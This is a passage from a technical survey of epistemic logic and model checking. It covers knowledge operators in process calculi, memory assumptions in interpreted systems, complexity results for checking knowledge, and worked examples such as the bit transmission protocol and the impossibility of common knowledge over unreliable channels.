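1. Extrusion moves Ann's message out of her space, which leaves s_Ann(heads) ⊔ s_Bob(tails) ⊔ s_Bob(tails → ↑_Bob bet).
2. S.2 joins the two constraints in Bob's space, and "tails" triggers the implication, which gives s_Ann(heads) ⊔ s_Bob(tails ⊔ ↑_Bob bet).
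3. Extrusion moves the bet out, which gives s_Ann(heads) ⊔ s_Bob(tails) ⊔ bet.

These steps are equations, so all the lines denote the same constraint. The store therefore does not record that Ann lied. The store would be the same if Bob had come to believe "tails" by himself and bet on it. But in the process algebra for lies described earlier, the history contains the lie as an event.

Lies addressed to nobody in particular are even stranger. In the logic that Haar and colleagues build on these functions, "Ann lies that φ" is equivalent to "Ann believes ¬φ, and φ is true", so it holds whenever Ann is mistaken about φ, even if she has said nothing. If the store records that the coin shows heads and she publicly claims "tails", the store becomes false. One can avoid this by treating the outermost store as a record of what people have said, not of what is true.

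Not every space function permits extrusion. Extrusion requires s_i(↑_i d) = d, so every constraint d must equal s_i(c) for some c. If i is also aware of its own beliefs, so that s_i(c) always entails s_i(s_i(c)), then every constraint d entails s_i(d), and i believes everything that is true. Haar and colleagues prove that an agent with extrusion cannot believe a contradiction, so in the Kripke version i cannot believe anything false either and is therefore omniscient.

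Guzmán and Valencia determine exactly which Kripke models allow extrusion for an agent. From each world, the agent's accessibility relation must lead to at least one world that it reaches from no other world. This condition suits the operator "at the next moment", whose inverse is "at the previous moment", better than it suits knowledge. In S5, the relation meets the condition only if the agent can tell all the worlds apart.

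### Knowledge built from belief

These results prevent s_i from representing knowledge in a system with extrusion, unless the agents know everything. Guzmán and Valencia instead define i's knowledge of c as the combination

c ⊔ s_i(c) ⊔ s_i(s_i(c)) ⊔ …

Agent i knows c when c is true, i believes c, i believes that it believes c, and so on. This knowledge operator provably satisfies E.1 and E.2 if the space functions are continuous, meaning that they preserve limits of growing information. In the Kripke version, the formulas that are always true are exactly the theorems of S4.

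Under this definition, a lucky guess can count as knowledge. If Bob believes "heads" for no reason, is aware of his belief at every level, and happens to be right, he knows it. If the coin shows tails, he does not know "heads" but believes that he does. He therefore does not know that he lacks this knowledge, so negative introspection fails.

### Observing one part of a process

Mardare (2007), in *Observing Distributed Computation*, also connects knowledge with location, but defines knowledge using possible worlds. The worlds are terms of a fragment of CCS with only 0, prefix and parallel composition. The logic combines HML with K_A and the process-splitting operator φ | ψ, which the logic of Toninho and Caires also has.

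Each agent A observes one module, which is a process that may run in parallel with others. K_A φ is true of a process if that process contains A's module and φ holds for every process in the model that contains the module. While the module is present, K_A follows the principles of S5. Agents have no memory, and a module becomes a different module once it performs an action. Mardare therefore uses three agents to represent Alice at three stages of a protocol.

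Agents A and B can also combine into an agent A | B, which observes both modules side by side. This agent can know more than the distributed knowledge of A and B. Suppose A and B each observe a copy of α.0. Each knows that at least one such process is running, and pooling this knowledge adds nothing. But A | B knows that at least two are running, because its module consists of two copies.

In Mardare's example, Alice wants to send Bob a secret, while Eve, who has the same key, may impersonate her. The definitions do not support Mardare's statement that Alice knows she can inform Bob, because a model that contains a process must also contain every process obtained by cutting parts of it away. Alice therefore always considers it possible that her module is running alone, without Bob there to receive the message. In general, an agent in this logic can know that certain things outside its module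 are absent, but never that something outside it is present.

### What a computer can decide

Mardare proves that model checking, validity and satisfiability (whether some model makes a formula true) are decidable for the logic, using the fact that its models are closed under cutting. Whether a formula is true depends on the structure of processes only down to a certain depth, and on the number of identical parallel parts only up to a certain limit. Cutting the processes in a model down to these limits does not change whether the formula is true, so it is enough to search finitely many finite models for any formula.

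Knight and colleagues provide a way to compare programs in their calculi, but no checking algorithm. Two processes produce the same results in all contexts exactly when they leave the same stores unchanged, and one can calculate these stores from the parts of each process. Whether a computer can make this comparison depends on the constraint system.

Romero and Rocha automate part of the task for the calculus with spaces and extrusion. Their constraints are quantifier-free formulas about integers and truth values. A solver decides whether a local store entails such a formula, and the rewriting system Maude searches the states a program can reach. Maude can search for a state in which a store is inconsistent, a fault has spread to the whole system, or a space contains enough information to reveal a secret. *Real-time rewriting logic semantics for spatial concurrent constraint programming*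 (Ramírez, Romero and colleagues, 2018) adds time limits on execution.

In Romero and Rocha's method, the spaces are part of the program state's structure, not of the formulas passed to the solver. The method covers local information but not the calculus in which E.1 makes that information true. Recursive programs can have infinitely many states, so a search that has found no violation may never finish.

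## What agents remember and what checking costs

An agent in PAi remembers everything it has noticed, whereas an agent in Mardare's logic of modules remembers nothing. Such assumptions about memory affect what agents know and how hard that knowledge is to check. Interpreted systems make the assumptions easy to compare, because they treat an agent's memory as part of its state.

### Interpreted systems

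In an interpreted system, every agent i has a local state at each moment, which contains all the information available to i. A global state consists of one local state for each agent. A run r is a sequence of global states r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on, and the point (r,m) is moment m of run r. A valuation specifies which basic facts hold. Knowledge has this truth condition:

Agent i knows φ at a point (r,m), written (r,m) ⊨ K_i φ, if and only if φ holds at every point (r′,m′) where i has the same local state as at (r,m).

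Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so knowledge obeys S5 whatever the local states contain.

Dechesne and Mousavi translate processes with PAi's audiences into interpreted systems, so that model checkers for such systems could in principle verify them. An agent's local state is the list of actions it has perceived under PAi's rules, without those that look like τ. Their small example is the process

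((1)?a || (2)!a) + (3)b ; c

Either agents 1 and 2 exchange the message a, which agent 3 perceives as a₀, or agent 3 sees b, which the others do not notice, and then everybody sees c.

| Actions so far | Local state of agent 1 | Local state of agent 2 | Local state of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | empty | empty | empty |
| a | a | a | a₀ |
| b | empty | empty | b |
| b, then c | c | c | b, c |

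Agent 1 has the same local state at the start and after b, so it doesn't know at either point whether b has happened. Once it sees c, it knows that b has happened, because c can only follow b.

In every system this translation produces, the local states start empty and grow by at most one action per step. Dechesne and Mousavi prove that every finite system of this kind comes from some process if there is only one action. With more actions and at least three agents, some such systems may not. For example, no process has a step that three agents perceive as α, β and γ respectively, because insiders see the action itself and all outsiders see the same public appearance.

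They also state that two agents are never too many, but this is wrong. Suppose the first step can look like any of these:

| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees |
|---|---|
| α | β |
| α | nothing |
| β | nothing |

The second row requires ρ(α) = τ, the third requires ρ(β) = τ, and the first requires ρ(α) = β or ρ(β) = α, so no single function ρ satisfies all three. The proof introduces extra actions with the missing appearances, but an insider would see the name of the extra action instead of α. Dechesne and Mousavi suggest letting an action's appearance depend on the agent, which solves the problem for any number of agents. The perception functions in Mousavi and Varshosaz's algebra of lies already work this way.

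### Four kinds of memory

Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, consider four assumptions about memory. Suppose each agent observes some part of every global state. The assumptions differ in when an agent confuses two points:

- Present observation: the agent observes the same thing at both points.
- Present observation and a clock: in addition, both points have the same time.
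- Perfect recall with a clock, or synchronous perfect recall: both points have the same time, and the agent has made the same observation at every step so far.
- Perfect recall without a clock, or asynchronous perfect recall: the agent has made the same observations in the same order, where an observation that stays the same for several steps counts only once.

An example adapted from *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) separates all four. Bob watches the lamp on a machine. The machine starts out healthy with the lamp on, and it may develop one fault, at any later step. If it does, the lamp goes out for one step, then the machine is repaired and the lamp stays on. Let f be "a fault has occurred", and take the four-step run healthy, healthy, dark, repaired.

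| Bob's memory | What he can use at step 4 | Knows at step 2 that there has been no fault | Knows f at step 4 | Knows at step 4 that the lamp was out one step ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation | on | no | no | no |
| Present observation and a clock | on, step 4 | yes | no | no |
| Perfect recall with a clock | on, on, off, on | yes | yes | yes |
| Perfect recall without a clock | on, off, on | yes | yes | no |

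K_Bob f is therefore true at step 4 under perfect recall but false under present observation, where Bob cannot tell a repaired machine from a healthy one. The clock lets him rule out a repair at step 2, because no machine can have been repaired that early.

An agent that remembers more can rule out more points. If Bob knows a basic fact under present observation, he also knows it under the other three assumptions, but he may know facts under those assumptions that he doesn't know under present observation. For example, a protocol can keep a secret from an eavesdropper who sees only the latest message but reveal it to one who records all of them, so secrecy checks should normally assume perfect recall.

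PAi is closest to perfect recall without a clock. Its agents never forget what they have seen, but they cannot count steps that look like τ. They can count repeated actions that they see, whereas under the definition above, an observation that stays the same counts only once. If no hidden action looks like τ, PAi agents have perfect recall with a clock.

Dechesne and Mousavi also test van Benthem and colleagues' version of perfect recall, which compares histories by going back one step at a time. PAi can violate it when an agent cannot see some steps. If agent 1 sees c but not b, it cannot tell the history "c" from "c, then b". One step earlier, it had seen nothing in the first history and c in the second, so it could tell them apart. This violates the definition even though the agent has forgotten nothing. The definition in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*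 avoids this problem by requiring only that the local state encode everything that has happened from the agent's point of view.

### Checking knowledge without memory

The complexity of model checking depends on the temporal logic as well as on what agents remember. CTL describes branching futures. For example, EF φ means that some run from the present state reaches a state where φ holds, and AG φ means that φ holds now and always on every run. LTL describes single runs, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. CTL* includes both logics.

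Under present observation, agents' knowledge does not depend on the past. A checker can therefore work on the graph of states and treat each agent's indistinguishability relation as another kind of edge. *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) shows that checking a formula of CTL with knowledge and common knowledge takes time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula.

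This result assumes that the input lists every state. Designers usually write a program instead, and its state graph can be exponentially larger than the program because of state explosion. The same problem is PSPACE-complete when the input is a program. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. All known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

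Polynomial memory is enough because the checker can evaluate K_Bob φ without building the graph. It goes through the states that look the same to Bob one at a time, tests whether the program can reach each of them, and evaluates φ there. The problem is PSPACE-hard because deciding whether a program can reach a given state is already PSPACE-complete.

### Adding a clock

If Bob has a clock, his knowledge depends on which states are possible at the current time. *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2011) therefore pairs each state with the set of all states the system could be in at that time. For the lamp, this set is {healthy} at step 1, {healthy, dark} at step 2, and {healthy, dark, repaired} from then on, which gives six pairs. If Bob can also see the set, ordinary model checking under present observation works on the graph of these pairs.

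The new graph can be much larger than the old one. Suppose a system starts in one of six separate loops with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states. The system has only 41 states, but the set of possible states takes 30,030 steps to repeat.

Huang and van der Meyden prove that when agents have a clock, checking CTL with knowledge is PSPACE-complete even if the input is an explicit graph. The same holds for CTL* with knowledge, and earlier work had established it for LTL with knowledge. Their proof for CTL* adds an agent that sees the whole state. "φ holds on every future run" then means the same as "this agent knows φ", because the agent is uncertain only about the future. Replacing the first with the second turns any CTL* formula into an LTL formula with knowledge.

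The time needed to check LTL without knowledge depends mainly on the formula, which is usually short, and grows only polynomially with the graph. Adding knowledge and a clock removes this advantage. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes that starts with NP, some fixed formula makes checking at least as hard as that level.

Checking is easier if the only temporal operators are "at some next step", "at some future time" and their duals. The problem is then in P^NP, which means that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. These operators can express many safety properties, such as "Bob never knows the secret".

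### Why perfect recall is expensive

If Bob has perfect recall with a clock, a checker cannot store all his possible histories, since their number grows without limit. But to evaluate K_Bob φ for a basic fact φ, it needs only the set of states the system could be in, given what Bob has seen. At each step, the checker replaces the states in this set with their successors and removes those that do not fit the new observation. In the lamp example, the sets are {healthy}, {healthy}, {dark} and {repaired}. A system with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets.

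To check K_Ann ¬K_Bob φ ("Ann knows that Bob does not know φ"), the checker must record a set of pairs for Ann, each consisting of a state and a set for Bob. The pairs include Bob's set because two histories that look the same to Ann can look different to Bob and leave him with different sets. With three states, Bob has up to 8 sets, which gives 24 pairs and up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) sets of pairs for Ann. For K_Carol ¬K_Ann ¬K_Bob φ, there are up to 2 to the power of about 50 million sets for Carol. Most of these sets never occur in a given system, but each agent added to the formula can add another exponential.

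No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Van der Meyden and Shilov (1999) examined LTL with knowledge for two agents in *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall*. Shilov and Garanina report that the problem is decidable but nonelementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time it needs. They prove the same for CTL.

Their proof uses agents' ignorance to express "for all". A history can encode a set X of numbers as a series of bits, where bit k is 1 if k belongs to X. An agent who sees everything except these bits knows φ exactly when φ holds for every set X that a history of this length can encode. So knowledge formulas can express statements with many alternations of "for every set" and "for some set", and deciding such statements is known to be nonelementary. The construction first uses one agent for each variable, and Shilov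 and Garanina then reduce the number of agents to two.

Some requirements can be checked without the nested sets. *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, by Cohen and Lomuscio, shows that for a logic of knowledge and past time, checking time grows polynomially with the size of the system for positive specifications and exponentially for negative ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested. For example, suppose Ann must always know that Bob knows a basic fact φ. This requirement fails if there are three runs such that Ann cannot tell the first from the second, Bob cannot tell the second from the third, and φ is false in the third. A checker can look for such runs by following three at a time, and a system with n states has only n³ combinations of states to consider.

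HML with knowledge and common knowledge is also easier to check. Shilov and Garanina show that checking one of its formulas at a given history is PSPACE-complete, because the formula can look only a fixed number of steps ahead. They illustrate this kind of logic with a puzzle in which an agent has to find the one coin of the wrong weight with M weighings. Their formula means that there are M weighings after which the agent knows which coin it is.

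However, the formula is true for any number of coins if M = 2, because the choice of weighings can depend on which coin is false. One can weigh the false coin against another and then against a coin known to be good. To require a method that the agent can follow, the formula must include, before each weighing, the condition that the agent knows that weighing will lead to success.

### When common knowledge makes checking impossible

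When agents have perfect recall and a clock, adding common knowledge to LTL or CTL makes model checking undecidable for two or more agents. Shilov and Garanina's construction encodes a Turing machine's tape of m cells as a history of m steps. Ann cannot tell a history that encodes one stage of the computation from one that encodes a half-finished next step, and Bob cannot tell the half-finished step from the finished one.

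A chain of histories in which Ann and Bob alternately cannot tell neighbouring histories apart therefore corresponds to a whole computation. That the machine has not halted is common knowledge if and only if the machine never halts with a tape of that length. An algorithm can check this for a fixed length. But a formula with a temporal operator such as EF can cover tapes of every length, and an algorithm that checked it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

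Shilov and Garanina cite an earlier result that common knowledge is undecidable without a clock, even if the formula has no temporal operators. Agents without a clock can confuse histories of different lengths, so the tape can grow along the chain. PAi avoids this problem only because it has no operator for repetition, which leaves finitely many histories to check.

The mu-calculus with knowledge is undecidable under perfect recall with a clock for the same reason, since it can define common knowledge as νZ.(φ ∧ K_Ann Z ∧ K_Bob Z). Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2012) restore decidability in *Model-checking an Epistemic µ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* by restricting such formulas. They let knowledge operators for different agents apply to formulas with a free variable, such as Z here, only if the agents' observations are comparable, meaning that one agent sees everything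 the other sees.

If Bob sees everything Ann sees, then Ann confuses any two histories that Bob confuses. A chain of confusions therefore never leads beyond the histories Ann already considers possible, so common knowledge between them is the same as Ann's knowledge, and the encoding of a computation no longer works. Checking remains nonelementary because formulas without free variables can still nest knowledge operators for any agents.

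### Formulas that do not switch between agents

Nested knowledge operators take much less computation to check when they belong to the same agent. Bob knows the same things in all histories that look the same to him, so inside K_Bob, a formula such as K_Bob φ has one truth value across those histories, and the checker can treat it as a basic fact. An inner K_Ann φ may be true in some of those histories and false in others.

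In *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024), Laura Bozzelli, Bastien Maubert and Aniello Murano determine the exact complexity of model checking LTL with knowledge for each fixed number of switches between agents in nested knowledge operators. The problem had been open for 20 years. When no agent's knowledge operator occurs inside another agent's, it is PSPACE-complete.

Bollig and colleagues add past operators and time limits to this case. Many practical requirements have this form:

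- Diagnosis: whenever a fault occurs, Bob knows within D steps that one has occurred.
- Diagnosis by a team: the same, but it is enough if at least one member of the team knows.
- Opacity: Bob never knows that a secret event has occurred.

The lamp system satisfies the first requirement with D = 0. If a fault instead left the lamp on and turned it red at some arbitrary later step, Bob would always find out eventually, but no limit D would be large enough.

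Bollig and colleagues prove that checking such formulas is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. The input is a Büchi automaton, an explicit graph that accepts only infinite runs that pass through marked states infinitely often. The extra complexity comes from the past operators, not the time limits. Two histories can end in the same state when an event p has occurred in only one of them, so the checker must store information about the past with each state. The number of combinations of state and past information can be exponential in the length of the formula, and Bob's set can contain any selection of them.

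The lower bound holds even for one agent and one knowledge operator. In the proof, a run lists the cells of a grid 2ᵐ cells wide, row by row, and includes two marks that the agent cannot see. Because the agent considers every placement of the marks possible, a single knowledge formula can compare each cell with the one above it, although they are 2ᵐ cells apart in the run. Bollig and colleagues leave open how the complexity grows when formulas both use past operators and switch between agents.

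The table collects these results. Except in the second row, the input is an explicit graph.

| Memory | Logic | Cost of checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation | CTL with knowledge and common knowledge | linear in graph size times formula length | Shilov and Garanina |
| Present observation, program as input | the same | PSPACE-complete | argument above |
| Clock | LTL, CTL or CTL* with knowledge and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Huang and van der Meyden |
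| Clock | knowledge with "some next step" and "some future time" | in P^NP | Huang and van der Meyden |
| Perfect recall, clock | HML with knowledge and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Shilov and Garanina |
| Perfect recall, clock | LTL or CTL with knowledge | decidable, nonelementary | van der Meyden and Shilov; Shilov and Garanina |
| Perfect recall, clock | LTL or CTL with common knowledge | undecidable | van der Meyden and Shilov; Shilov and Garanina |
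| Perfect recall, clock | mu-calculus with knowledge | undecidable | Bozianu and colleagues |
| Perfect recall, clock | the same, with comparable observations where required | decidable, nonelementary | Bozianu and colleagues |
| Perfect recall, clock | LTL with knowledge, no switching between agents | PSPACE-complete | *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* |
| Perfect recall, clock | the same, with past operators and time limits | EXPSPACE-complete | Bollig and colleagues |
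| Perfect recall, no clock | common knowledge without temporal operators | undecidable | Shilov and Garanina, citing earlier work |

A modeller can sometimes get the benefit of perfect recall with the computational complexity of present observation by storing the relevant memory in the state. In the lamp example, adding one variable that Bob can see, recording whether the lamp has been out, is enough for him to know f at step 4. This at most doubles the number of states. But it is hard to know in advance which memories matter. When checking secrecy, leaving one out can make a protocol look safe even though an eavesdropper with a better memory could learn the secret.

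## Algorithms for checking statements about knowledge

Under present observation, where agents have no memory beyond their local state, a checker gets from process terms and a formula to a verdict in three steps:

1. Generate the reachable states. Start from the initial states and add successors, using the rules of the process language, until no new state appears.
2. Compute each agent's classes. States belong to the same class for agent i if i has the same local state in all of them. The local state can simply be the process term that i has yet to run.
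3. Label the states. Go through the subformulas from the smallest to the largest and work out the set of states where each is true.

For Lomuscio and Penczek, a system satisfies a formula φ if its initial state is in the set computed for φ. Raimondi and Lomuscio, in *Towards symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems via OBDD'S*, require every reachable state to be in that set, which is equivalent to checking AG φ at the initial state. In PAi, the process algebra of Dechesne and colleagues, states include histories, and step 2 compares what an agent has seen of those histories, but step 3 is unchanged.

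### Knowledge as an operation on sets

Let G be the set of reachable states and ⟦φ⟧ the set of those where φ is true. Negation takes the complement in G, and "and" takes the intersection. For knowledge, the checker discards every state that agent i cannot tell from a state where φ is false:

⟦K_i φ⟧ = G − {g : g ~_i h for some h in G where φ is false}

Since ~_i is an equivalence relation, the checker can process one class at a time, keeping the class if φ is true at every state in it and discarding it otherwise. The temporal formula AX φ, "φ holds at every next state", has the same kind of algorithm but uses transitions instead of ~_i. The checker can also use the same operation for "everyone knows" and distributed knowledge by replacing ~_i with the group's relation.

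For common knowledge, the checker uses the same greatest fixed point as the epistemic mu-calculus Eµ. With the subscript G for the group, Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek, in *From bounded to unbounded model checking for temporal epistemic logic*, write it as

νZ.E_G(φ ∧ Z).

The algorithm uses the greatest fixed point, because the least is always the empty set. To compute the greatest, the checker starts with all the reachable states as Z and replaces Z with E_G(φ ∧ Z) until nothing changes. After k rounds, Z contains the states where φ preceded by k copies of "everyone knows that" is true. Each round but the last removes at least one state, so the procedure stops on any finite graph.

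### The bit transmission protocol

A sender has to pass one bit to a receiver over a line that can lose messages in either direction. In the version in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018), the sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements once it has the bit and never stops.

In CCS with named processes that can refer to themselves, let channel c_x carry the bit x and channel d the acknowledgement:

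- S_x = c̄_x.S_x + τ.S_x + d.T_x
- T_x = d.T_x
- R = c_0.R_0 + c_1.R_1
- R_x = c_x.R_x + d̄.R_x + τ.R_x

The sender S_x can deliver the bit, lose a message (τ), or receive an acknowledgement and become T_x, which sends nothing more. The receiver R waits for a bit and then becomes R_x, which can receive the bit again, deliver an acknowledgement, or lose one. The whole system is S_x | R, where restriction prevents other processes from using the channels. It has six reachable states, including two initial states, one for each value of the bit.

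| State | Bit | What has arrived | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n0 | 0 | nothing | S_0 | R |
| b0 | 0 | the bit | S_0 | R_0 |
| a0 | 0 | the bit and an acknowledgement | T_0 | R_0 |
| n1 | 1 | nothing | S_1 | R |
| b1 | 1 | the bit | S_1 | R_1 |
| a1 | 1 | the bit and an acknowledgement | T_1 | R_1 |

The sender's classes are {n0,b0}, {a0}, {n1,b1} and {a1}. The receiver's are {n0,n1}, {b0,a0} and {b1,a1}.

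Let p be "the bit is 1", and let κ abbreviate K_R p ∨ K_R ¬p, "the receiver knows the bit". To evaluate K_R p, the checker finds the states where p is false, which are n0, b0 and a0. It discards the receiver's classes that contain these states, {n0,n1} and {b0,a0}, and keeps {b1,a1}. It then evaluates the larger formulas in the same way.

| Formula | Meaning | True at |
|---|---|---|
| p | the bit is 1 | n1, b1, a1 |
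| K_R p | the receiver knows that it is 1 | b1, a1 |
| K_R ¬p | the receiver knows that it is 0 | b0, a0 |
| κ | the receiver knows the bit | b0, a0, b1, a1 |
| K_S κ | the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit | a0, a1 |
| K_R K_S κ | the receiver knows that the sender knows this | nowhere |

The last row is empty because each of the receiver's classes contains a state where K_S κ is false. At a1, for example, the receiver cannot rule out b1, where all its acknowledgements have been lost. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) obtains the same results from a version with Boolean variables.

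Temporal formulas can then use these labels. EF K_S κ is true in all six states because an acknowledgement can always get through. However, the line can also lose every message, so from each of n0, n1, b0 and b1, some runs never reach a state where K_S κ is true. To prove that the protocol succeeds, a designer must assume that such runs do not occur.

For common knowledge of κ, the first round leaves {a0,a1}, the only states where both agents know κ. The second round removes both, because the receiver cannot tell a0 from b0 or a1 from b1.

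### Common knowledge over an unreliable line

The sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement. If this message arrived, the receiver would know that the sender knows κ, but the sender would not know that it had arrived. Each additional message can add one level of knowledge, but whoever sends the last one never knows whether it arrived.

The six states form a chain in which one of the agents confuses each pair of neighbours:

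a0 — b0 — n0 — n1 — b1 — a1

Only facts that hold in all six states are therefore common knowledge, and these were already common knowledge before the first message. Halpern and Moses prove a general theorem of this kind in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. They assume two things about the network:

- From any moment on, it is possible that no further message arrives.
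- An agent that receives nothing during some interval considers it possible that nobody else received anything either.

By the theorem, if two runs have the same starting configuration and clock readings, and no message has arrived by time t in one of them, then a group of two or more agents has the same common knowledge at time t in both.

The proof removes messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive. Some member of the group did not receive that message and has received nothing since. By the second assumption, this member cannot tell the run from one in which the message never arrived. Common knowledge is the same at any two points that a member cannot tell apart, so removing the message does not change it. The same argument applies to each earlier message until none is left. In the six-state chain, for example, the step from a1 to b1 removes the acknowledgement, and the step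 from b1 to n1 removes the bit.

The theorem requires only that an agent's knowledge depend on its history and that whatever it knows be true. It therefore also covers agents with perfect recall, so a better memory would not help the sender and the receiver. A shared clock does produce some common knowledge without any messages, such as the fact that it is five o'clock.

Halpern and Moses apply the result to two generals who must attack together or not at all, and whose messengers may fail to get through. They show that whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. It follows that if neither will attack without having received a message, they never attack under any correct protocol.

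### When the reachable states depend on knowledge

As in PAi, the states can be generated first only if the processes don't test what agents know. One can also describe the bit protocol as a knowledge-based program, in which the sender transmits while K_S κ is false. In the version of Knapp and colleagues, the receiver acknowledges while it knows the bit and does not know that K_S κ holds. Evaluating these conditions requires the reachable states, which depend on the conditions.

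In this case, the conditions, when evaluated on the six states, permit exactly the transitions needed to reach those states. The receiver's second condition never fails, so the receiver sends acknowledgements forever.

Other programs have more than one solution. Suppose an agent cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0, and has two options:

- If it knows that x is not 1, it may set x to 3.
- If it knows that x is not 3, it may set x to 1.

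If the reachable values are 0 and 1, the agent can't exclude 1, so only the second option is available, and it leads to 1. But the same argument shows that 0 and 3 are consistent.

Some programs have no solution, as in the algebra of lies. Halpern and Moses consider a line that delivers every message after five rounds, and a sender that transmits a bit unless it knows that the receiver will eventually get it. If the sender ever transmits, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not have transmitted, but if it never transmits, the bit will not arrive, so it should have transmitted.

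Knapp and colleagues deal with such cases by computing two sets of states at once, those that must be reachable and those that may be. They treat "the agent knows φ" as true if φ holds in all similar states that may be reachable, and as false if φ fails in a similar state that must be reachable. Suppose the second option of the agent above sets x to 2 instead, and the agent can also set x to 1 unconditionally. Then 1 must be reachable, so the agent never knows that x is not 1, and 3 is unreachable. The agent then always knows that x is not 3, so 2 must be reachable. Both sets end up as {0,1,2}.

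For the original program, the two sets remain different, at {0} and {0,1,3}, which reveals the circularity. Knapp and colleagues prove that the sets always become equal if every agent can tell the time from its local state. This condition is close to Wang's, which requires that agents can count the steps. The problem does not arise in Aldini and Fusco's language, because a guard refers only to the relations stored in the current state.

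### Sets of states as Boolean formulas

Labelling states one by one becomes impractical when there are billions of them. Symbolic model checking instead represents a whole set of states by a Boolean formula. For the bit protocol, three variables are enough: p for "the bit is 1", q for "the bit has arrived" and t for "an acknowledgement has arrived". The formula t → q then represents the set of reachable states, which are six of the eight possible combinations.

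A relation needs a second copy of the variables, marked with primes, for the other state. Agents confuse two states when everything they see agrees:

- Sender: (p ↔ p′) ∧ (t ↔ t′)
- Receiver: (q ↔ q′) ∧ (q → (p ↔ p′))

The formula κ holds exactly where q does, so K_S κ is the same as K_S q. To compute it, the checker first describes the states that the sender cannot tell from a reachable state where q is false:

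∃p′ ∃q′ ∃t′ ((t′ → q′) ∧ (p ↔ p′) ∧ (t ↔ t′) ∧ ¬q′)

1. The last part makes q′ false, so t′ → q′ requires t′ to be false.
2. Since t and t′ agree, t must be false too.
3. The variable p′ can copy p, so p may have either value.

The whole formula therefore reduces to ¬t. Its complement within the reachable states is t ∧ q, which describes a0 and a1, as in the table. Without the condition t′ → q′, the sender would also have to allow for an acknowledgement without a delivered bit. The formula would then be true everywhere, and the sender would never know anything about q.

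Checkers usually store such formulas as graphs called binary decision diagrams. Each node tests one variable and has one edge for each value, and every path ends in "true" or "false". The diagram includes identical parts only once and omits tests that don't affect the result. The diagram for t → q tests t and, if t is true, also tests q. It needs no node for p. Adding 20 variables that can take any value would multiply the number of states by about a million without enlarging the diagram.

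With a fixed order of variables, each Boolean function has only one reduced diagram, so the checker can detect that a fixed-point computation has finished by comparing two diagrams. The order strongly affects the size of the diagrams used to check knowledge, because an agent's relation consists mainly of equalities between variables and their copies. The diagram for n equalities grows in proportion to n if each variable is next to its copy, but it must distinguish 2ⁿ combinations of values if all the originals come first.

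Model checking with decision diagrams is still hard in the worst case. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) prove in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* that checking epistemic logic on models stored as decision diagrams is PSPACE-complete, even without events that update the model. The same complexity holds for an alternative that describes each agent's relation with a short "mental program", although this method has not been implemented. Translating between the two representations can make a description exponentially longer, and they show that this is unavoidable when translating from programs to diagrams.

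### Searching for a violation of limited length

A bounded model checker looks for runs of at most k steps that violate the requirement. It encodes this search as a Boolean formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the checker increases k and tries again.

Suppose a designer claims that as soon as the bit has arrived, the sender knows this: AG(q → K_S q). A violation consists of two runs. One reaches a state where q is true, and the other reaches a state where q is false but the sender's local state is the same. If w_0 and w_1 are copies of the variables for the first run and v_0 and v_1 for the second, the formula for k = 1 combines these conditions:

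- w_0 and v_0 are initial states.
- The protocol permits the steps from w_0 to w_1 and from v_0 to v_1.
- q is true in some w_i and false in some v_j, where w_i and v_j agree on p and t.

A solver can satisfy it with n1 → b1 as the first run and n1 → n1, where the message is lost, as the second. This refutes the claim after one step, and the designer can see from the two runs why it fails.

In Kacprzak and colleagues' encoding, most temporal or epistemic operators add one run. A common-knowledge operator adds k runs, because a violation may be a chain of up to k confusions. The method suits faults that occur early in a very large system, because the solver does not have to process the rest of the system. It works poorly for true requirements such as AG(t → K_S q), because no value of k gives a violation, and the absence of short violations proves nothing until k is large enough to cover the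 whole model.

Bounded checking in this form can find cases where an honest participant is ignorant, but it cannot search for leaks, because a few runs are not enough to establish a leak. To refute "Bob always knows φ", it is enough to find one run where φ is false and that Bob cannot tell from the actual one. But refuting "Eve never knows the secret" requires showing that the secret is the same in *every* reachable state that Eve cannot tell from the current one.

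Kacprzak and colleagues also give an unbounded method, which covers the whole logic. It turns K_i φ into a formula with universal quantifiers ("φ holds in every reachable state that agent i cannot tell apart from the current one") and uses a SAT solver to eliminate them. When the solver finds a counterexample, it adds a clause that excludes it and similar ones, then deletes from that clause the variables describing the state that agent i cannot tell apart from the current one.

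For K_R p in the bit protocol, one counterexample has q and all the primed variables false. The clause q ∨ p′ ∨ q′ ∨ t′ excludes it, and deleting the primed variables leaves q. The next counterexample has q true and p false, and yields the clause ¬q ∨ p. Together the two shortened clauses are equivalent to q ∧ p, which describes b1 and a1, and no counterexample remains.

### Formulas as automata

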